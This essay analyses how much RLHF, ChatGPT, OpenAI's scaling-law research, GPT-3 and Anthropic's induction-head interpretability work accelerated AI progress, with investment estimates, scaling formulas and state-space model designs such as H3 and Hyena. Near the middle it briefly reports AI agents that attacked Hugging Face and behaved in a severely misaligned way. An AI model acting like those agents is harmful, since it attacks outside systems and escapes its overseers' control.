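Adding $10 billion to $500 billion gives a speed-up of seven days, and adding it to $200 billion gives 18 days. Christiano estimated less than a week for a one-year increase of this size. He gave diminishing returns as one reason for uncertainty. If 1 percent more money buys 0.4 percent more progress, the speed-up falls to between three and seven days, which is close to his estimate.

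Habryka instead adjusted the estimate upward. He expected much of the extra money to go to companies trying to build AGI, and guessed that it would shorten timelines three to five times as much as other AI spending. Multiplying seven days by three and 18 days by five gives a range of about three to 13 weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly affected the race between companies, and his final estimate was eight to 16 weeks. An unlikely outcome can account for a gap of this size. For example, a 10 percent chance of a 40-week speed-up adds four weeks to the average.

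In February 2023, after seeing the figures for ChatGPT's early growth, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. He did not recalculate the speed-up in weeks, but a proportional increase would make it 12 to 24 weeks.

### Checking the investment figures

Habryka's guess about new companies was good. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put private investment in AI companies in 2023 at about $96 billion. That was less than in 2022, but funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion. So at least among private investors, ChatGPT and its rivals seem to have redirected money more than they increased the total. Redirected money can still speed up AGI if it moves from, say, software for sorting invoices to training large language models.

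Spending inside the big technology companies is harder to check because they did not publish separate totals for AI. One commenter thought Habryka's guess was much too high. The commenter assumed that four companies each spent $50 billion, an average worker earned $300,000, and each dollar of salary came with two dollars of other spending. Each company would then have about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. He suggested $50 billion for all the major companies together.

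With his figure, the world's total would be about $150 billion. If ChatGPT still accounted for $10 billion, that would be nearly 7 percent of the total, or 24 days. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion as a share of the variation in the total. If that share stays the same, the $10 billion shrinks along with the total, and the answer is still 2 to 5 percent. An error in the total therefore has little effect on Habryka's argument. It depends more on his guesses about how much investment varies and how much of that variation is due to one product, and nobody in the discussion had data on either.

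His multiplier of three to five also depends on how the rest of the money was spent. Habryka had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AGI research shortens timelines ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. Suppose a tenth of all AI investment went to AGI research in 2023. The average dollar then had 0.19 times the effect of a dollar spent on AGI research (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1). ChatGPT's extra money would have had about five times the average effect per dollar if all of it went to AGI research, and about three times if half did, which matches his range. But if half of all AI investment had already been going to AGI research, the multiplier could not be more than 1.8.

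### Removing ChatGPT and removing RLHF

The calculations so far count the $10 billion as money that would never have arrived without ChatGPT. Christiano thought it made more sense to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment, and the extra money arrives evenly over a year, holding back ChatGPT would have removed 104/365, or 28 percent, of the first year's extra money. Applying that percentage to the range of three to 13 weeks gives about one to four weeks. Christiano's estimate for the release was also one to four weeks, though he did not say he reached it this way.

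GPT-4's release date also suggests an upper limit. If everything that followed ChatGPT would otherwise have followed GPT-4, ChatGPT brought it forward by at most 15 weeks. Habryka's original range slightly exceeds this limit, and his raised estimate far exceeds it. He could still be right if GPT-4 would have made less of an impression, or if ChatGPT changed how companies competed as well as when they started. Christiano told Patel only that there was a "reasonable chance" GPT-4 would have caused the splash, and that it might have had to wait for GPT-4.5.

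This reasoning applies to the decision to release ChatGPT but not to the invention of RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF for GPT-4, which would have been a different model without it. The speed-up from RLHF depends on how well a chatbot trained by imitation would have done and how soon someone else would have developed the method. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, which was Habryka's minimum estimate, it accounts for 11 to 46 days of the three to 13 weeks. If another team would have brought the same method to market six months after ChatGPT's launch, half of the first year's extra money would have come anyway, which reduces the speed-up to five to 23 days. If another team would have had it ready by November 2022, the speed-up is zero.

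### Which assumptions change the answer most

The table's baseline estimate for the effect of RLHF is about 10 days, based on the middle of Habryka's ranges and the assumption that half of the effect would have happened anyway. Each row changes only one assumption from this baseline.

| Assumption | Middle value | Values tried | Speed-up due to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | $10 billion | $5 billion to $15 billion | 5 to 16 days |
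| Total AI investment in 2023 | $350 billion | $500 billion to $150 billion | 7 to 24 days |
| Effect of the added money, compared with the average dollar | 4 times | 1 to 5 times | 3 to 13 days |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | 50% | 10% to 100% | 2 to 21 days |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 50% | 10% to 100% | 2 to 21 days |

The bottom two rows matter most, since each can change the answer tenfold. Christiano and Habryka spent much of their exchange on the $10 billion and the size of total investment, but each of these changes the answer only about threefold, so better financial data would not settle much. One could in principle test RLHF's share by giving the same base model the best possible supervised training and comparing the result with the RLHF version, but this would not test replaceability. Christiano described a lasting difference between them, in which he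 sees technology as driven mostly by fundamentals and Habryka sees it as more random. Christiano's view implies a low number in the last row, and Habryka's implies a high one.

The uncertainties also multiply. The estimated speed-up from RLHF is less than an hour if every assumption takes the value in its range that gives the smallest effect, and six months if every assumption takes the value that gives the largest. Both extremes are unlikely, since all five guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction, but a single figure such as 10 days suggests too much precision.

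Christiano's estimates for his own work and for ChatGPT are consistent. If ChatGPT's release brought AGI one to four weeks closer and RLHF was responsible for half of that, RLHF accounts for about four to 14 days. Christiano was one of several people who developed RLHF, so a few days for his own work is about what one would expect.

### What the sums leave out

AI progress depends on more than money. When chips are scarce, some extra investment only raises their price, so the speed-up is smaller than the amount invested would suggest. A speed-up may also make later progress slower. Christiano told Patel that half to two-thirds of a slowdown would be offset later. If the same share of a speed-up is offset, Habryka's estimate of eight to 16 weeks falls to roughly three to eight. Christiano's own estimate of one to four weeks might not need this correction, because he called it all-things-considered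 and may already have included the effect.

Other omissions could make the effect larger. The simple formula covers one year of extra investment, but a successful product can raise spending permanently. Suppose investment was already doubling every year and ChatGPT made it 2 to 5 percent higher from then on. Spending would then reach every later level 10 to 26 days earlier, and any milestone that depends only on the total amount spent would arrive earlier by the same amount. If investment had been growing more slowly, the same percentage increase would bring milestones forward by more, because spending without ChatGPT would have taken longer to reach the same level. Christiano estimated one to two weeks for a lasting increase, and said this depended on how fast investment was growing and how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

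A change in the growth rate would matter much more than a change in the level. If ChatGPT raised the annual growth of investment from 100 percent to 110 percent, spending would be about 28 percent higher after five years, and the gap would keep widening. None of the estimates above includes an effect like this, though the small chance Habryka gives to a huge change in the race may be partly meant to cover it.

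Estimates in weeks also can't measure the effect of having more competitors. Christiano suggested that more people entering the field was probably more important than the change in timelines. The estimate would be the same whether two cautious laboratories were in the lead or six companies were racing each other, as long as AGI arrived on the same day.

### What a week is worth now

AI now advances further in a week than it did when Christiano worked on RLHF. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that models can complete with 50 percent success, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected the results of recent models downward by up to 20 percent, so 89 days may be somewhat too short. The UK AI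 Security Institute later gave a longer doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using an 80 percent success rate, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 196 days, it grows by 2.5 percent in a week. With a doubling time of four months it grows by about 4 percent, and with 89 days by nearly 6 percent. At the four-month rate, if a model could manage 10-hour tasks, its successor a week later could manage tasks of 10 hours and 24 minutes. Christiano's highest figure for the release, four weeks, would make tasks about 17 percent longer at that rate, and Habryka's eight to 16 weeks would make them between 37 and 89 percent longer.

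These conversions assume that a speed-up of one week in 2023 is still a week today. That is right if ChatGPT brought all later AI development forward, including investment and data-centre construction. If the early work instead gave the field a fixed amount of extra progress, the lead shrinks as the field speeds up, because the same progress now takes less time. Four days of progress at the 196-day rate take only about two and a half days at the four-month rate. Christiano's speed-up of a few days from 2017 to 2020 may therefore be even smaller now, unless his work also caused some of the later acceleration.

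## Scaling laws and the decision to build GPT-3

ChatGPT needed a strong base model as well as human feedback, and its base model was a successor to GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, 15 months after GPT-2. It had 175 billion weights, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Dario Amodei, who had started OpenAI's safety team, pushed for a model of that size. He and several close colleagues had also measured how language models improve as they grow. Some critics think this work did more harm than RLHF because it made the models stronger, whereas RLHF mainly made them easier to use.

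### How loss falls with scale

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.66, for example, means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 7 percent.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, the amount of training text and the compute used in training. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked at OpenAI, led the project with Sam McCandlish, and Amodei guided it. The team trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They also varied the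 shape of the networks, which hardly affected the loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers.

Scale mattered much more, and its effect followed power laws, in which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount:

Loss with N weights and ample text = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Loss with D tokens and a large enough model = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

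Loss with compute C, used as well as possible = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3's pre-training took 3,640 of them. The last formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 for ten. Over that range, the typical probability of the right token rises from 7.0 to 9.4 percent. Each further tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 percent, because 10^−0.05 is 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

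These returns were poor but dependable. A laboratory could train a few cheap models, fit a line to their results and estimate how well an expensive one would perform. The largest model in the experiments was about the size of GPT-2, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening. They knew it had to flatten eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Their formulas contradicted one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a figure they thought could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3's training run used a little less compute than that, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that the trend had continued with only small deviations.

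### Dividing the compute between size and text

Training compute (C) is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." By their rule, a laboratory that has trained a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens and now gets ten times the compute should train a model with 5.4 billion weights on 37 billion tokens. Developers had often trained small models until they stopped improving, but Kaplan and colleagues recommended training a very large model and stopping early.

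OpenAI followed this advice. The GPT-3 paper explains that OpenAI trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual because of the scaling analysis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also traces models such as GPT-3 to that analysis.

Two years later, DeepMind corrected the rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and estimated the best division of compute between weights and tokens in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, compared models of different sizes at the same compute, and fitted one formula to all the results. Each method suggested that weights and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the laboratory in the example should train a model with 3.2 billion weights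 on 63 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues partly attributed the error to the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the weights at each step. Developers start with large adjustments and shrink them on a schedule fixed in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made shorter runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, because partway through a long schedule the adjustments are still large and the loss is higher than it needs to be. Many of the OpenAI models also had fewer than 100 million weights, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly at larger sizes. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the OpenAI rule and traced its difference from DeepMind's to other causes, including how the OpenAI team had counted compute and tuned its training.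 They found that matching the learning rate schedule to the length of the run was not essential.

By then, other developers had copied GPT-3's recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues give the sizes and token counts in this table.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
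| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind tested the new rule with Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the weights and more than four times the training text. It outperformed every larger model that DeepMind compared it with. On MMLU, a test of exam questions, it scored 67.5 percent, over seven points more than Gopher. It was also much cheaper to run.

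The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives an idea of what the earlier mistake cost:

Loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and the limited amount of training text. If α and β are equal, the best number of tokens per weight is the same at every compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that when both exponents are 0.35, the best ratio is 20 if B is about 2.85 times A. With these values, a model with 40 billion weights trained on 800 billion tokens would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of the compute. MT-NLG, which had even fewer tokens per weight than GPT-3, could have been matched with about a third of its compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind results, cites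 a finding that the best number of tokens per weight is lower for better data.

The 2020 scaling laws paper gave OpenAI good reason to expect that a much larger model would work, but its recipe for dividing compute between model size and training text wasted a good deal of that compute. The paper also encouraged other laboratories to spend more on training. If they would otherwise have trained smaller models on more text, the recipe slowed them down for about two years.

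### Why a safety team wanted larger models

Several of the people behind this work later founded Anthropic and discussed their motives in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation the company recorded. One founder, whom listeners identify as Amodei, says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. Another says the scaling work belonged to the safety team because its members thought forecasting AI trends would make people take them, and safety, seriously. A founder also recalls the fear at the time that powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people. A language model, by contrast, would have to learn much of what people leave unsaid.

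They said this years later, as leaders of a company that depends on large models, but there is earlier evidence for the first motive. In 2019 Amodei told Karen Hao, who quotes him in *Empire of AI*, that he wanted a language model that people could give feedback on and that was strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. OpenAI's first RLHF experiments on language, published the same year, used a version of GPT-2.

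This motive explains GPT-2 better than GPT-3. The 2019 experiments and the 2020 summarisation project both worked on models with fewer than 7 billion weights, so finding out whether human feedback worked on text did not require GPT-3's 175 billion. A larger model might have helped with debate and the other methods planned to follow, but Christiano has said most of that work did not go well on GPT-3 either.

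The forecasting motive had a different weakness. Evidence that larger models reliably improve is a sign to investors as well as governments that powerful AI may be coming, and the scaling law may even be more useful to investors. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that overall loss is predictable but particular abilities are not. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right, while the model with 13 billion got 8 percent and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Someone planning for misuse needs to know when a model will gain a particular dangerous ability, which can't be predicted from the loss curve, whereas a company selling a general-purpose model can benefit from average improvement.

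Still, the safety team had wanted to convince people that much more capable systems were on the way, and the smooth curve was correct and sufficient for that purpose.

### The case against building GPT-3

Hao describes how OpenAI decided to build GPT-3. The company had warned that GPT-2 could be misused, so it had to consider whether a larger model would be more dangerous. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, at a time when people considered a few dozen chips a lot for one training run. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train a single model. Some colleagues doubted this would work, and others thought a gradual increase would be more careful and scientific.

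Critics in the AI safety community take this as evidence that the people most worried about AI were pushing for speed while others at OpenAI wanted to slow down. They argue that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT at least a few years closer, and that nothing the safety team learned could make up for it. They also argue that without the safety team's work on GPT-2, OpenAI might never have had the billion dollars, or the computers, that made GPT-3 possible. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers demonstrated an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, because he was the last important sceptic of Microsoft's planned investment, and it impressed him just enough for the deal to go ahead.

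The critics don't claim to give both sides, and some of their details need correcting. The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, not in December, when OpenAI presented it at a conference. GPT-3 followed GPT-1, which had 117 million weights, by just under two years rather than three, which strengthens their point about speed. But they are wrong to say that training on a library's worth of text was unheard of outside OpenAI and that Google avoided copyrighted text. In 2019 Google trained its T5 model on about 750 gigabytes of text from ordinary web pages, nearly eight times the size of the collection OpenAI used for its scaling experiments.

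Amodei also did not make the decision alone. Alec Radford had developed the GPT method for reasons unrelated to safety, assembled the data for GPT-2, and helped write the software for the scaling experiments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had believed in large networks for years and wanted to test the idea on this type of model. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman favoured the largest attempt possible. With those people in charge, OpenAI would probably have built a larger successor to GPT-2 even if the safety team had objected. That model might have been smaller than GPT-3 or come later, since it was Amodei who pushed to use all 10,000 chips at once.

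### Would others have done it anyway?

The usual reply to the critics is that this progress was coming anyway, and for the scaling law itself, the evidence for that is good. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). Using about 50 years of graphics processor time, they found power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better network designs lowered the error but didn't change how steeply it fell with more data. The researchers wanted to help developers decide how much data and computing to buy, and they didn't mention safety as a motive. They cited a 2016 speech recognition paper from Baidu, with Amodei as its first author, that had found a similar pattern. His interest in scale therefore went back to commercial work he did before joining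 OpenAI.

A group based mainly at MIT came closer still. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019), they combined model size and data size in one formula and tested it on nine sets of images and text. On two of them, they fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of weights and an eighth of the data, and predicted the error of the larger models to within 5 percent on average. The core of the formula is a sum of three terms, one for data, one for model size and one for the error that remains however large both become. Hoffmann and colleagues later used a formula of the same form to correct OpenAI's rule. In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the MIT paper makes similar predictions and say it appeared after they had finished their own work.

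OpenAI tested much larger models than either group and added the link between performance and compute. The largest language model in the MIT paper had 41 million weights. But anyone with the MIT formula could have used a few lines of algebra to work out how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, so OpenAI's discovery probably advanced the field by months rather than years.

GPT-3 is a harder case, because somebody had to be willing to pay for it. Other companies were already building larger models. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion weights in 2019, Google's largest T5 had 11 billion, and Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion in February 2020. From GPT-2 to Microsoft's model, the record grew about elevenfold in a year. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size early in 2021, around eight months after OpenAI did. The slower growth from Nvidia's model to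 Microsoft's gives a date in the autumn of 2021, about 16 months after GPT-3. These estimates are crude, since each uses only two models and assumes that companies would have kept increasing their budgets at the same rate. They also assume that GPT-2 existed. Nvidia's model copied its design, so one can reasonably expect a longer delay if GPT-2 had not been built either.

Rivals' response to GPT-3 is mixed evidence on whether they would have built such a model without it. Hao emphasises that their leaders barely changed course before ChatGPT. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated large language models as one project among many. If the leaders of rich companies saw GPT-3 working and still would not commit to such models, it is hard to believe they were about to build one unprompted. Yet companies did build models of that size. Huawei announced one with 200 billion weights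 11 months after GPT-3, and companies in South Korea, Israel and the United States soon followed. Google published PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT. Until ChatGPT, most companies lacked the will to spend without limit and to release such models to the public.

However, most of these developers were following OpenAI. Several trained on about 300 billion tokens even though their models were quite different sizes. That would be a strange coincidence if they had worked independently. Their speed is therefore poor evidence of how soon they would have acted without GPT-3.

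Anthropic's founders have themselves weakened the argument that scaling was inevitable. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI were "among the first believers" in the idea that more compute would keep making models better. In the recorded conversation, a founder says of the value of betting against a consensus, "You're adding so much that is not being added by anyone else." The remark is about such bets in general, and the founders discuss several. But if few people believed in scaling in 2019, few were about to do it. The more the founders claim to have seen further than the rest of the field, the less they can claim that the field would soon have done the same thing without them.

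### Publishing the law and training the model

OpenAI trained GPT-3 and published the scaling law that had helped to justify the training, two actions that critics often treat as one. Kaplan and colleagues published their results in January 2020 but had them by about September 2019, judging from their footnote on the MIT paper. OpenAI could have used the results to plan GPT-3 without publishing them, so publication affected only other laboratories.

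The effect of "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" is difficult to isolate because GPT-3 followed only four months later, but some evidence suggests that GPT-3 mattered more. Baidu's paper had been public since 2017 without setting off a race to build giant language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had seen OpenAI's work first-hand, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and, according to Hao, circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling language models. DeepMind therefore already knew the argument, but GPT-3 persuaded it to put more resources into the idea.

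The published law may still have changed what people concluded from GPT-3. Without it, a rival could have seen GPT-3 as a one-off success that the next tenfold increase might not repeat, rather than as one more point on a trend that showed no sign of ending. Ganguli and colleagues write that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models and turn their development from trial and error into something more like ordinary engineering, where a company can compare the cost of a result with its value. They believe this predictability drives rapid development and is part of why many institutions began producing large models, though they did not measure the effect. They worked at Anthropic, and five of them had also written the 2020 paper, so they were in a good position to know and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much their own work had sped up their competitors.

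Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models could recommend products, to show policymakers how scaling might affect the economy. Larger models did better, with hardly any training for the task. The experiment illustrates the difficulty with publishing forecasts, because the same result would interest anyone deciding whether to invest.

Publishing was harder to avoid for a team that wanted to be taken seriously, because people outside the company couldn't be persuaded by a graph they hadn't seen. But OpenAI could have shown that the trend was smooth while withholding its advice on how to divide the compute, or the details of how it trained GPT-3. Anthropic has since moved in that direction, explaining in its 2023 statement of its views on safety that it generally does not publish capabilities work because it doesn't want to speed up progress. OpenAI's advice was mistaken, however,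 so keeping it secret would have hidden the mistake, and rivals might have wasted less compute.

### Leading in order to make AI safe

Amodei's second answer to people who worried about speed was that if OpenAI got well ahead, it could use the time to make its models safe before releasing them, whereas a careless competitor in the lead would release them at once. How well this works depends on who controls the release. OpenAI used its lead to find customers, opening GPT-3 to selected outside developers in June 2020, within weeks of announcing it, and charging for it from that October. Hao reports that Amodei had not intended this and felt Altman had misled him.

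He and a group of colleagues then left to start Anthropic, and scaling laws gave them a reason to hurry. If each generation of models was going to cost much more than the last, a new company would soon be unable to afford to compete. One of those who left told Hao that they were "on a clock". Research that was supposed to help a careful laboratory stay ahead therefore contributed to its authors' decision to start another competitor.

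Some people at OpenAI also wanted to move early to avoid an overhang of unused computing power. Christiano recalls this as a fairly common motive there and thinks the effect was real. Altman made a version of this argument in 2023. But he also tried to persuade the United Arab Emirates to invest heavily in new chip factories, which is hard to reconcile with that argument because more factories would let companies scale up faster later.

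Amodei still defends the decision to take part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they are willing to hold them back, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He also argues that when a sizable number of companies can build powerful AI, it matters enormously how they do it. That condition clearly holds in 2026, partly because of GPT-3. It held much less in 2019, when, by Hao's account, only OpenAI was ready to spend so heavily on a language model.

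He concedes more about speed in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). He writes that Anthropic had sought a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly, by showing that a careful company could succeed and making others compete on safety. He now thinks spending on safety is not enough and companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons: AI is increasingly able to develop better AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved in a severely misaligned way.

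The essay does not call GPT-3 a mistake. Someone could consistently support speed in 2019 and restraint in 2026 if a month was worth much less to safety then than it is now. Critics think the essay comes too late, because the companies he wants to slow down are in a race that his own work helped to start.

It also tests whether a careful leader can influence the others. Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators ongoing access to their systems, that laboratories in democratic countries agree on limits to AI progress, and that governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic would adopt the first measure on its own, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also supported the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow down. A rival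 therefore agreed to follow Anthropic's example on the measure that would slow development least, but Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone.

Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the writings of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he objects to letting the companies set the pace, since one of them is winning the race and preparing to go public. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes, because regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build. If he is right, the claim that someone else would have built GPT-3 anyway depended partly on the rules of the time. No law in 2019 stopped a company from training as large a model as it could afford, and Amodei's team put its effort into building such a model first.

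## Interpretability and the design of new model architectures

Scaling laws helped developers decide how large to make a model, while interpretability research has influenced how models are designed. In March 2022, a team at Anthropic published a study of how language models copy patterns, as part of its work on safety. Nine months later, a group led from Stanford University used tests based on that study to improve a network design that needs less computation than the transformer, which GPT-3 uses. Several developers now build related designs into large language models. Safety researchers disagree about how much interpretability contributed to these designs and whether they should publish less interpretability research.

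### How a model continues a pattern

Transformers depend on attention, an operation that compares each token with every earlier one and copies information from the relevant ones. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this separately. Researchers at Anthropic studied very small transformers using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computation inside a network step by step. They found a type of head that continues repeated patterns and named it an induction head.

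*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A model with induction heads predicts "sat" as the next word, using two heads in different layers. The first head copies information from each token into the one after it, so "sat" carries a record that "cat" came before it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the second head attends to the token with that record, "sat", and makes it more likely as the next word. The same mechanism works on random strings of tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorized phrases. A transformer with only one layer can't do this, because the second head needs the output of the first.

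Olsson and colleagues made a much broader claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, and it lets a user teach GPT-3 a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. They measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In 34 transformers, this ability appeared abruptly and early in training, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed at the same time. When the researchers altered the network so that induction heads formed at a different point, in-context learning appeared at that point too. They also switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times to see what each contributed.

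Olsson and colleagues had strong evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models made only of attention layers. For large models they had only correlations, and they warned that something else might explain them. They were interested in safety, because an ability that appears suddenly during training might be dangerous and a model that learns from its prompt is harder to predict after a long conversation. They were trying to explain the transformer, and researchers elsewhere used their findings to design competing architectures.

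### What state-space models lacked

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every pair of tokens. A text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a summary of the text so far, called the state, which stays the same size however long the text becomes. At each token it computes

New state = A × old state + B × current token

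Output = C × new state + D × current token

The letters stand for tables of numbers that the model learns in training. If the state is a single number and A is 0.9, each token's contribution shrinks by a tenth at every step, leaving 35 percent after ten steps, whether the token was a person's name or a comma. Because A, B, C and D are the same at every step, the whole text can be processed at once during training, using a method whose computation grows as N log N for N tokens. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens then takes about 13 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for attention. Generating text also takes less computation than with attention, since the model uses only its current state and not a record of every earlier token.

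By 2022, state-space models did well on audio and other continuous signals but were clearly worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why using two artificial tasks, chosen because Anthropic's study had linked such tasks to in-context learning. In the induction task, the model sees a special marker in the middle of a string and again at the end, and must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then the letter "a", and must answer "2".

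Small attention models solved both tasks, and two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), failed. Fu and colleagues concluded that those designs lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens in different parts of the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. By the method they describe, H3 would solve "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" like this:

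1. A short-term memory holds the previous token. When the current token is "2", the memory contains "a".
2. One part of the layer watches for "a". It multiplies the current token by a number that is zero unless the previous token was "a", so only the "2" gets through.
3. A long-term memory stores the "2" for the rest of the text.
4. A second multiplication blocks the output of the long-term memory unless the current token is "a". At the final "a", the "2" comes out.

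H3 solved both tasks almost perfectly. The group then trained larger models, with about 125 million weights, on ordinary web text. The table gives their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of one in 20, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
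|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | (all attention) |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid with ten H3 layers and two attention layers outperformed the transformer. The older designs did fairly well on associative recall, where random guessing would score 25 percent. But on a harder version with longer strings and more symbols, described in the group's blog post *H3* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2023), S4D scored 20.1 percent, GSS 27.1 and H3 99.1.

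The tests were an imperfect guide to language ability, since S4D beat GSS on both tasks in the table but was worse on web text. Still, the design that solved the tasks, which the researchers had built by fixing the failures they had diagnosed, was by far the best of the three state-space models at language.

The researchers later trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. With long prompts, a 1.3-billion-weight hybrid produced text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. Part of that progress came from FlashConv, a faster way of running state-space models on graphics processors, which did not draw on interpretability research.

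### Hyena, Mamba and the hybrids

Some of the same researchers soon generalised H3. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) replaced H3's memories with a longer chain of filters and multiplications. They say that mechanistic interpretability guided their choice of tests, which they made harder with more symbols and much longer strings. On strings of 131,000 tokens, Hyena answered 97.2 percent of associative recall questions correctly, while none of the other attention-free designs got above 2.3 percent. A Hyena model with 355 million weights nearly matched a GPT model of the same size, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1, and used about 18 percent less compute. The researchers also found that designs ranked in the same order on the artificial tests as on real text.

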